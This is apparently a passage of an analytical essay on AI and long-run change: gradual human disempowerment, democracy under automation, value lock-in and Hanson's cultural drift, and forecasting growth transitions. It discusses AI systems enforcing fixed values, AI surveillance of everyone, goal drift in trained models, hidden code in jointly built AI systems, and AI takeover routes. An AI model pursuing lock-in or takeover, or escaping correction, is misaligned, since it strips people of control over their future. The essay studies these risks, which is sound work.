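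In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so most production is for people. But most people earn the money they spend by working. If firms replaced workers with AI, more of the economy could serve the aims of AI systems or their owners. People might still grow richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

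The argument about culture is more speculative. A belief that badly harmed the people who held it used to die out with them, because ideas needed people to spread them. AI systems could keep such a belief going without human believers. The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now easily imitate it. But Sydney did little harm, and companies usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour, so people still had control in this case.

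The claim about states is closest to Garfinkel's. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices, enforce laws and fight. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment provided about 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might resemble the Gulf monarchies, which rely largely on oil revenue and don't need to bargain with taxpayers.

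Kulveit and colleagues also argue that using one institution to fix another can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. This prevents poverty, but people now depend on a government that no longer depends on them, and the companies can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, likewise expects AI to end the mutual dependence between owners and workers. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic, and thinks there might be no AI growth boom if it happened.

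### Would people let it happen?

In an interview recorded in August 2025, Wiblin put several objections to David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. One was that if people own all the AI systems, the profits should go to people and make them more powerful. Duvenaud replied that legal ownership may not be enough. He gave the example of English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections before the industrial revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He conceded that people might still keep a small share of a huge economy forever.

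The comparison with aristocrats is only partly convincing. Aristocrats lost influence to other people, who owned the new factories, whereas Wiblin's objection assumes that people will own the new machines too. The comparison does show that a group can lose political power without anyone seizing its property. Even if people as a whole owned the machines, most of them might own very little.

Wiblin also pointed out that unemployed people would have more time to protest, and AI to help them. Duvenaud thinks this is why governments would restrict protest. If 30% or 40% of people could spend all day blocking roads, he says, a state that allowed it would collapse. Governments would also have less reason to let people move around freely if nobody had to get to work. But his reply assumes that governments could suppress a very large movement, and that police and soldiers, or the machines replacing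 them, would obey.

People could also resist long before they lost their bargaining power. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI use after striking in 2023, and American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban they wanted. Dorrell quotes Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who expects popular resistance to send events in different directions rather than "in a straight line". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual disempowerment scenarios, observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If strikes, laws or elections interrupted that progress, people might have time to build new protections.

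Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would weaken resistance. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that did not, and a country that did so could fall behind its rivals. This is plausible, but states have often accepted costs to protect their citizens, and democracies can agree on common rules. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) argues that growth and government action may offset much of the harm in advanced democracies. His view assumes that governments will continue to respond to voters, which is the point in dispute.

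### Habit or bargaining power?

Democracy might survive automation if people support it out of habit and conviction, and if parties, courts and officials keep following its rules. But if it survives only because governments need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, it should weaken as automation makes people less useful in those roles.

Some existing cases suggest that democracy can persist out of habit after the conditions that favoured it have gone. The United States ended conscription in 1973 without taking the vote from anyone. Retired people have little power to strike, yet elected governments compete for their votes and spend heavily on their pensions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, whereas the Gulf monarchies had never been full democracies when they found it. But these democracies still need most of their working-age citizens to work, so none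 fully tests what would happen if automation removed that need.

Recent setbacks for democracy don't settle whether automation would undermine it either. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study finding that only a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once such a decline begins. These declines started before AI had replaced many workers, so something else must have caused them, but they do show that habit often fails to protect democracy.

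Better evidence would come from comparing countries or regions as automation spreads at different speeds.

| Change to look for | If habit sustains democracy | If bargaining power sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages | Governments respond to voters as before | Governments pay less attention to voters |
| Strikes stop disrupting production | Former workers keep their rights and benefits | Governments cut benefits and restrict protest |
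| Machines replace soldiers and police | Courts and elections still constrain leaders | Leaders ignore unfavourable rulings or results more often |
| Owners no longer need educated workers | Voters keep public schools well funded | School funding falls even where voters want it |

Researchers would have to separate these effects from those of unemployment itself, which can also damage democracy. German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, when Hitler took power, but German industry still needed workers. Researchers could compare places where people lost their jobs in a recession with places where machines permanently replaced workers. If bargaining power matters, democracy should recover less often in the second group, even where governments pay people enough to live on.

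## Could values stop following the economy?

Habit can keep a democracy going for a while after the conditions that favoured it have gone, but habits usually weaken as new generations replace old ones. With AI, a government might avoid this by putting its values into machines that never aged or changed their values, and so keep those values through any later change in the economy. This would be value lock-in, a state in which one set of values keeps control of the future for a very long time. Farming and industry each changed what people thought was right, but after lock-in a new economy might no longer do so.

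### Why earlier attempts failed

The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which uses this example, gives several reasons why governments have not lasted. Foreign enemies defeat some in war, as they did Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders die, and their successors want something else. New technology spreads new ideas, as the printing press spread Protestantism. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders or stage a coup.

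Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck. He later argued that changes of leader were the main cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer. A ruler who lived forever would still have to deal with enemies, rebels and new technology to stay in power.

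William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes other attempts to make one set of values permanent. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics.

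Rulers clearly want lock-in badly enough to kill for it, but these cases don't show that they can achieve it. It was easier to destroy a rival's values than to preserve one's own. Elizabeth reversed Mary's policy soon after succeeding her. The Catholic Church got rid of the Cathars for good, but less than two centuries later it began losing much of Europe to Protestantism.

### Storing values exactly

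Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change this. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

The argument's first premise is that people could store values without losing any detail. Written laws record only a small part of what their writers thought. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing, and they left too little detail for us to work out what they would say. A stored mind could answer new questions. A state might keep emulations of its founders, or an AI system that had talked through thousands of difficult cases with them.

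Copying errors don't have to build up either. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular bit wrong. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error falls to about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the state would keep copies on different continents so that no single earthquake could destroy them all. This is the strongest part of the argument, because engineers already know how to correct errors in data.

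### Machines that enforce them

The second premise is that AI systems could do the work of officials and soldiers while sharing the institution's goals. Stored values have no effect unless someone acts on them, and every past ruler relied on officials and soldiers who had aims of their own.

Nobody yet knows how to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. The AI would not need to be smarter than people. It could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals.

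Even a loyal system has to keep learning, and learning could change its goals. Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile on unrelated subjects. To guard against this kind of change, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could reload an original copy to judge difficult cases, test its systems in simulated crises, and let many copies with different experiences vote. MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

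Voting would remove random errors, but not a change that affected every copy in the same way, such as an argument that persuaded them all. The institution could stop its systems from considering such arguments, or even halt philosophy and technology. Finnveden and colleagues admit they can't identify and rule out every source of drift.

This premise is therefore more convincing for a rigid institution that would accept stagnation than for a liberal one. A government that wants to stay in power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone would have to give up one of those aims if a new technology led people to want a different government.

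### An institution without rivals

The last premise is that an institution with overwhelming military and economic power could prevent anyone from overthrowing it. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or settling space without permission. Loyal AI systems could watch for all of these.

Using AI to watch everyone constantly would be extremely expensive at first. Finnveden and colleagues thought that computing power renting for about $10 an hour in 2022 probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. At that price, one AI watching one person day and night would cost $88,000 a year. Watching all 8.2 billion people would cost about $720 trillion a year, six times world output in 2025. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 6% of 2025 output. Finnveden and colleagues report that the price of computing has fallen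 between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

They conclude that a society could probably remain stable for trillions of years if it met no aliens. They don't argue that this will happen, and they think some stability could be good, for example to protect basic human rights.

MacAskill goes further, arguing that lasting effects of this kind are reasonably likely to begin in our lifetimes. He thinks a regime could reach "lock-in escape velocity", where leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure their position for another 20, then another 40, and so on.

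Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of collapse falls. Suppose the regime has a 5% chance of collapsing in each stage, even as the stages get longer. It would have a 60% chance of surviving ten stages, which would take over 10,000 years, but it would almost certainly collapse eventually. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves at each stage, the regime has about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

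MacAskill adds that future rulers may not need to watch anyone if they can design the minds of the next generation to approve of the regime. Designing minds could preserve the moral mistakes of the time even without a dictator, because parents and companies might all choose minds that agree with them.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar in 2026, considers how the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government. If that could happen, they would prefer the project to be led by a government rather than a company, because corporate boards were not designed to control political power. An AGI that obeyed a chief executive would probably make that person an autocrat.

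Holden Karnofsky uses the idea of lock-in to argue that this century could shape the very long-run future, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names it as one of the weakest parts of his case.

### Hanson's reply

In his 2022 Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argued that immortality doesn't give a mind stable values or control of the world. Nations, cities and clubs can outlive all their members, yet their values change. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep altering it and it still decays. Immortal minds could also go on competing with one another. Hanson thinks only one of the takeover routes MacAskill describes, a single AI that improves itself extremely fast, could come close to working, and he doubts that this will happen.

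The comparison with nations is weak, because no nation can bring back its founders to check on its present leaders. Software is a better comparison. An old program often fails because everything around it has changed, even if its code is intact. A preserved mind would likewise have to learn about a new situation before judging it, and that learning could change its values. Hanson's doubts about a sudden leap by one AI don't rule out a slower takeover. Finnveden and colleagues also consider a case in which most of the world's powers agree to set up a dominant institution.

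Hanson's larger worry is that values are already changing badly. In his Overcoming Bias post *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures stay adaptive only if there are many of them, if harmful ones die out, and if neither their surroundings nor their own customs change too fast. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. War, famine or disease soon weakened any culture that picked up harmful customs, and its neighbours took over.

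Since then, those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and, in Hanson's view, into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Wealth and peace keep almost every culture alive, whatever its customs, while activists push for big changes that have little to do with survival. Businesses still copy good ideas and go bankrupt after bad ones, so technology keeps improving. But one person can't easily change a norm that everyone else enforces, such as the right age to marry. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* traces the idea to biology, where Hanson thinks selection between species matters more than selection within them.

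Hanson's main example is low fertility, as it was with the dreamtime, but he also suspects that rising mental illness, excessive regulation and overspending on education and medicine are symptoms. He expects world population and the economy to peak and then shrink. Religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) have been doubling about every 20 years. At that rate, a group of 2 million would match the present world population in 240 years. Hanson thinks such groups would then grow rich and start to drift too.

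Falling birth rates in very different countries support Hanson's view. His claim that there is a single world culture is harder to accept, since Jackson and colleagues found that national values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022. Their data came from surveys of the public, so Hanson could answer that elites agree even where the public doesn't. The other symptoms he cites are also open to dispute. For example, a society may spend more on medicine simply because it has become richer.

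"Maladaptive" also doesn't mean "bad". Hanson answers that lineages with maladaptive habits disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants should care. This won't persuade people who would rather have a good life and few descendants, or who hope to influence the future through ideas.

In Hanson's view, AI would not necessarily solve the problem. He thinks AI systems would add to cultural selection only if they could develop their own cultures. If developers kept them faithful to present human values, the systems would preserve whatever harmful drift had already happened.

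### Who should stop competition?

MacAskill wants humanity to delay irreversible decisions, perhaps for centuries, while people debate which values are best. He calls this the "long reflection". It would need limits on competition, since otherwise the most aggressive or fastest-growing society might determine which values prevail before the debate ends. He acknowledges the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values.

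Hanson thinks a central power strong enough to protect the debate would also be strong enough to end it. He adds on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a world government would face no outside threats, so it could survive even if it did harm. He also sees signs that empires decay from within, and in *Will World Government Rot?* he asks whether global governance will too.

Hanson worries more about a well-run world government. He has long promoted "futarchy", in which voters choose goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself and please its residents. It might block every rival while its population lived comfortably and shrank towards extinction.

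Hanson accepts that lock-in could happen, and his remedy includes a mild form of it. He would have large states commit to a "sacred" long-term goal that they couldn't reach if civilisation collapsed. Other values could still change as long as they served that goal.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, takes a position between the two. He points out that farmers displaced foragers even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed, so nobody chose farming for humanity. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. A world government, strong cooperation between states or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent such a future.

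Assadi uses this to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. If competition must decide the future whenever all these protections are missing, that probability is at least the probability that they are all missing. Leaving aside extinction and AI takeover, someone who thought each protection had an even chance of being missing, assuming the others were, would have to put an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more.

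The authors' answers to two questions explain most of their disagreement.

| | Will competition keep reshaping values? | Would change in values be good? |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden and colleagues | A dominant institution could stop it | It depends, but change through voting or moral reflection may be worth protecting |
| MacAskill | It could well end this century | Yes, if it comes from reasoning and empathy, but military or economic success is no sign of better values |
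| Hanson | Yes, unless a central power stops it | Yes, if selection keeps cultures adaptive, but drift without selection is harmful |
| Assadi | Yes, unless one of his protections exists | Left open, though the loss could be catastrophic |

MacAskill and Hanson both fear that one power could end competition and lock in bad values. They differ most about what happens if competition continues. MacAskill thinks competition could destroy what is valuable, while Hanson thinks a lack of competition is already destroying it.

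Historical evidence can't show which of them is right about what is good. Hanson is probably right that human values would change a lot even without AI. But someone who disliked the direction of that change could take it as a reason for more control over the future, not less. Hanson also doubts that people must use all their influence over AI early, because they might be able to keep rewarding and correcting its behaviour for a long time.

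### Several powers with fixed values

If AI lets several rival powers each preserve their values perfectly, but none can conquer the rest, the first two premises hold and the last one fails.

If defence is much easier than attack, lock-in could still happen within each country. Some foragers, perhaps including the Andamanese, kept their way of life on remote islands that ships couldn't yet reach, while farmers took over the continents. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be equally easy to defend, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely.

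If attack is easy, or if power depends on economic size, selection can continue even though nobody changes their mind. For example, two equally large economies might grow at different rates, one by 10% a year and the other by 6% because it spends more on its people's leisure. After a century, the slower economy would have only 2.4% of their combined output. The world's values overall would have shifted towards those of the faster economy, even if neither economy's own values had changed.

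Finnveden and colleagues give a reason why values might stop following the economy. Human societies have often needed particular beliefs to get people to fight or work, but AI systems could do both equally well for almost any final goal. A power that valued leisure could therefore work as hard as its rivals now and enjoy the leisure once it was safe. But it would have to postpone what it cared about, perhaps for centuries, and Assadi is unsure whether people would do that.

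The powers could instead sign a treaty to stop competing, and build AI systems together to enforce it. Each would have to be sure that the others hadn't hidden anything in the systems' code. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest but would accept fakes. The winning program let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. MacAskill thinks better tools for understanding AI could make such treaties possible in principle.

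If the treaty worked, it would preserve a compromise between the powers' values. If it failed and attack was easy, the economy could keep shaping the world's values by determining which powers survived, much as it did when farmers displaced foragers.

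## Can a few past transitions support a forecast of another?

Only two changes in how people make a living, to farming and to industry, have transformed both growth and values across most of the world. To forecast a third from them, and to connect it with AI, we need four premises:

1. The past transitions were events of the same kind.
2. They followed a regular pattern, both in how much growth sped up and in how far the economy grew between them.
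3. The next transition will fit that pattern.
4. AI will cause it.

If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, then all four together have a 41% chance. The forecast could still come true even if a premise were false, because the argument that machines could replace workers doesn't depend on any historical pattern.

Hanson openly assumes that the pattern will continue. He answers readers who find his forecast too fantastic by saying that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. That is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast merely for being strange, but it doesn't support his forecast, because many strange forecasts have been wrong.

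The growth record also can't show what would cause the next transition. Hanson expected a new growth mode within about a century. But according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He could hold both views because he expected emulations of human brains to come first.

### A prediction from three numbers

In Hanson's preferred model, the CES version, growth sped up by 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 doublings. A speed-up of 7.2 doublings means that growth became 2^7.2, or nearly 150, times faster. If we treat the three figures as independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution, a standard formula gives the range that should contain the next one 95% of the time:

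mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of past cases, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. With three cases, t is 4.30. The mean is 7.47 and s is 0.38, so the range is 7.47 ± 1.88 doublings, or roughly 48 to 650 times faster.

One of the three figures compares the growth of human output with the growth of animal brains, which is not really the same kind of event. Without it, only two cases remain and t rises to 12.7. The table also applies the formula to Hanson's other model, the sum of four exponentials.

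| Past speed-ups, in doublings | 95% range for the next speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| CES model: 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 48 to 650 times faster | 3.5 days to 7 weeks |
| CES model without brains: 7.9, 7.2 | slightly slower to 39,000 times faster | 85 minutes to 7 years |
| Sum of four: 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 32 times slower to 48,000 times faster | 3 hours to 480 years |

With only the two human transitions, the range includes no speed-up at all.

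Even Hanson's projections from the sum of four, each of which repeats one past speed-up, run from 0.05 to 4 years. Half of them fall outside the CES model's range of 3.5 days to 7 weeks. The choice of model therefore matters more than the sampling error in the first row, yet the two models fit the data almost equally well. A 95% range allows for chance differences between cases, but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

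The method does better in one test. Suppose someone in 1700 had known only the first two speed-ups in the CES model, 7.3 and 7.9. By averaging them, that person would have predicted an industrial doubling time of 4.7 years, close to the model's 6.3. But the world economy's quickest doublings have taken about 15 years, three times as long as predicted.

The spacing of the transitions is less regular. In the CES model, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming before the next mode took over. Under industry, it had already doubled more than 9.2 times by 2000, and it has more than doubled since. Either the next transition is late, or the number of doublings varies too much to predict when it will come.

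### The case for an outside view

An outside view is a forecast made from the record of similar past cases. The argument for it comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) found that forecasters rely too heavily on the details of the case at hand. Writers and scientists keep underestimating how long their projects will take, even when their earlier ones ran late. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. Each problem is unlikely, but at least one of them may well happen. A forecaster who starts from how long similar buildings usually take doesn't have to predict which problem will occur.

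Roodman applies this reasoning to growth. An economist who looks only at present conditions might reasonably expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up. But growth has changed enormously over the long run, so a forecast that ignores this history is probably overconfident. Roodman uses the disagreement between the two forecasts to look for what each leaves out, rather than simply adopting the outside view.

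Kahneman and Tversky were cautious about forecasts of this kind. They warned that long-term forecasters always lack directly relevant data on past outcomes, and that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. They also noted that choosing the past cases takes judgement. A publisher estimating a novel's sales, for example, could look at the author's other books, at books on the same subject or at all hardback novels.

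Kahneman and Tversky advised forecasters to stay close to the average of past cases when outcomes are hard to predict. A publisher has many past books to compare, but economic growth has had few transitions, and the average depends on what we count as a case. The average century brought almost no acceleration, while the average transition between growth modes brought a speed-up of about 177-fold in the CES model.

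### Which past cases should we use?

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* for arguments in which each side picks the set of past cases that suits it. He contrasts Hanson's growth modes with a reader's claim that belief in a coming "singularity" belongs with all beliefs in a coming new world, and that such beliefs have been right 0% of the time.

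| Past cases | What they suggest about AI |
|---|---|
| Changes of growth mode | Growth becomes over a hundred times faster |
| Major inventions adopted in the United States since 1870 | Income per person keeps growing at about 2% a year |
| Earlier AI booms | Enthusiasm fades before AI reaches human level |
| Forecasts that growth will become infinite | The date passes and nothing special happens |

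Hanson has used two of these comparisons himself. AI Impacts reports that, taking an outside view, he saw no difference between the current AI boom and previous ones. That comparison is much less convincing now that AI can do much of the work of skilled programmers.

Forecasts of infinite growth have a poor record. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Von Foerster's date for infinite population passed in 2026. These failures are good evidence against trusting the exact date at which a curve becomes infinite, but weaker evidence against large accelerations, since growth had already sped up greatly before either man wrote.

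The 150 years of steady American growth all come from one country during one growth mode, so they don't count as 150 separate cases. A farmer in 1700 could have pointed to a much longer period without industrial growth.

Even people who agree on the period can get very different dates by measuring different things. Roodman fitted the same model to four series running from 10,000 BCE to the present. The median date at which the model projected infinite values was 2047 for world output, 2175 for population, 2028 for world income per person and 2065 for income per person in France. The model also fails badly on the past when fitted to either income series. In a typical simulation starting in 10,000 BCE, income becomes infinite before 6600 BCE.

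Hanson, replying under “Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter, agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and said that his case had never rested only on projecting another jump from the last three. He thought a comparison should be judged by how well grounded the concepts behind it are. This standard is sensible, but applying it requires the details that an outside view was supposed to avoid. To argue that AI is more like farming than like electricity, we have to say what AI does, for instance that it could replace workers and not just help them.

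### Choosing transitions in hindsight

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the usual reason for distinguishing farming and industry from other major changes. Electricity and the internal combustion engine changed many parts of life, but neither changed civilisation as fundamentally as farming did, or raised human well-being as dramatically as industry did.

This ranking is reasonable, but it selects the cases by their results. Suppose a historian lists 20 inventions that people thought revolutionary when they were new, and growth sped up greatly after two of them. Anyone who studies only those two will conclude that revolutionary inventions speed up growth, although growth sped up after only one in ten of the inventions on the full list. AI already belongs on such a list, but we won't know whether it is one of the few inventions followed by much faster growth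 until we have later growth data.

Writers haven't agreed on the short list either. Roodman describes one from 1947 by François Meyer, who put the upswings in human development at 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The gaps between these dates are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is roughly 40% as long as the one before. If the pattern had continued, the next upswing would have come around 2010. Two of Meyer's four dates match nothing in Hanson's list. With thousands of years of events to choose from, someone looking for a regular sequence can probably find several.

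This objection applies less to Hanson than to Meyer, because Hanson fitted his modes to a series of output figures rather than picking them from a list of events. But he still had to decide how many modes to allow, how to join them, and whether to include the growth of brains.

People who compare AI with the same past transition can also draw different lessons from it. Hanson takes a 145-fold increase in the speed of growth from the Industrial Revolution. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the same comparison but concludes that AI will automate tasks more than whole jobs, that disruption will often come before the benefits, and that institutions will matter more than the technology.

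### How much evidence does an explosion need?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) argues against the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it is far more intelligent than people. Thorstad criticises a model by Bostrom in which an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. He thinks such claims are improbable before we look at the evidence, so they need correspondingly strong evidence. He points out that fast growth often flattens out, as population growth did.

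Thorstad also objects to arguments that are "local rather than global". The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines, using the computing pioneer Alan Turing as his example. Thorstad replies that one early success can't show what will happen after many rounds of improvement, when the easy ideas have been used up. The same objection applies to growth modes, because two accelerations from very low levels of technology may tell us little about a third from a much higher level.

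Thorstad also disputes Bostrom's assumption that computing improved rapidly with roughly constant effort. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and progress continued only because companies spent far more on the research.

Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that continues through many tenfold increases. He distinguishes the claim he is attacking from weaker economic claims, which he thinks deserve serious consideration, so his case doesn't rule out world output growing by 30% a year. Some of his evidence also depends on the scale of measurement. He reports that exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, because every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

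His demand for extraordinary evidence also depends on which past cases are used for comparison. Growth of 30% a year looks extraordinary compared with 150 years of 2% growth, but less so compared with ten thousand years in which growth twice became more than a hundred times faster.

### Does history have laws?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that we can't predict history scientifically. His main reason, according to *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of his work, was that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and we can't scientifically predict what people will discover.

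Popper also thought that human society was a "unique historical process" (quoted in Farnam Street). We can test a law of physics by dropping a cup repeatedly, but we can't rerun history. History can therefore give us trends but not laws, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also draws. Unlike a law, which holds everywhere, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. For example, world population followed von Foerster's curve until people began to have fewer children.

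The 1959 reviewer thought Popper had claimed success too early. Popper's argument works best against predictions of particular discoveries, and people can sometimes forecast a rate without knowing the discoveries behind it. The number of transistors on the best computer chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, doubling about every two years. An engineer in the 1970s could have extrapolated this growth without knowing how anyone would achieve it. But it was still a trend in Popper's sense, because it depended on companies' willingness to keep spending more. His argument counts equally against a confident forecast that growth will stay at 2%.

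Historians often object on more practical grounds. In *Flipping the Narrative in ‘Slouching Towards Utopia’*, Sean Manning criticizes economists' "grand narratives" of exponential growth. Where good local records survive, as in England and ancient Babylonia, he sees living standards rising and falling in cycles, with ordinary people consuming perhaps twice as much in the best times as in the worst. Europeans were taller in the poor early Middle Ages than under the rich Roman empire. Manning thinks exponential growth is typical only of the period since the nineteenth century.

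Manning's examples are evidence against a smooth curve running through all of history. They are less of a problem for Hanson, because income can rise and fall in cycles while total output grows slowly, and because Manning himself prefers to think in "phase changes". Manning also makes his own long-range forecast, that physical limits will probably end growth in prosperity within a century or two.

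Fisher and Severini find similar assumptions on both sides of the debate about AI. People who expect AI to transform society assume technology will keep improving exponentially. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who rejects this, assumes growth follows S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72% of people. In the United States, it has since reached about 92%.

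Fisher and Severini conclude that these are disagreements about history and philosophy more than about technology, and that evidence may never fully settle them. They are right that knowing how AI works doesn't make someone an expert on economic history. But researchers can test important parts of these disagreements, such as whether AI can do a scientist's job without help.

They also warn that belief in a coming transformation could help cause it, because companies and governments that think advanced AI is inevitable will race to build it first. The first farmers had no theory of growth modes to act on, but people today can read such theories and try to hurry or prevent the next transition.

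### Possibility, direction, date and speed

Long-run growth has become a hundred times faster before, so such a change is possible. A forecaster who knew only the past 150 years might give it almost no chance.

The past transitions give weaker support to the view that the next big change will be a speed-up. Both past changes of growth mode were speed-ups. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for small samples, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases. For two speed-ups out of two changes, it gives (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or a 75% chance that the next change will be a speed-up. If we count the slowdown since the 1960s as a third change, the chance falls to 60%.

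We can't usefully predict from past transitions when another would begin or how fast the economy would then grow. The industrial economy has already doubled more times than either the foraging or the farming economy did. If we use only the transitions to farming and to industry, estimates of the next doubling time range from minutes to years. To narrow down the date or the speed, we would need evidence about AI itself, such as how quickly factories could build robots.

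### Two changes in values

We have even less basis for forecasting values than growth, because researchers agree on measuring growth in doublings but have no common unit for values. Morris rates four attitudes, Inglehart and Welzel use two dimensions, and Hanson describes two clusters, so nobody can say whether values changed more in the shift from foraging to farming or in the shift that followed. We therefore can't calculate even a very wide prediction interval for values.

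The direction of the next change in values is also unclear. In Morris's ratings, people went from opposing political hierarchy to favouring it and back again, while their tolerance of violence fell at both transitions. If values swing back and forth, the next era might favour hierarchy, but if they follow a trend, it should tolerate even less violence. Three eras are too few to show which pattern is real, or whether different attitudes follow different patterns.

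Two past transitions are too few to identify what caused values to change. Income, energy use, schooling, city life and safety from famine all increased with industry. Because these rose together, Hanson's theory and Morris's both fit the two transitions.

We have somewhat more evidence about farming than about industry. Farming societies with kings and cities developed separately in the Americas and in the Old World, which gives us at least two nearly independent cases in which hierarchy followed farming. Industry spread from Britain through trade, empire and imitation. Countries that industrialised later may have copied values along with machines, so we can't treat each one as an independent case.

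The past does show that people can come to accept what their ancestors would have rejected, such as obedience to a king. People or machines in a new economy may therefore hold values that seem repugnant today. But it is much harder to infer what those values will be. Someone in 1700 who knew only how farming had changed foragers' values might have expected the next economy to bring even more obedience and more inequality between men and women. Yet within about 250 years, most industrial countries had given women the vote.
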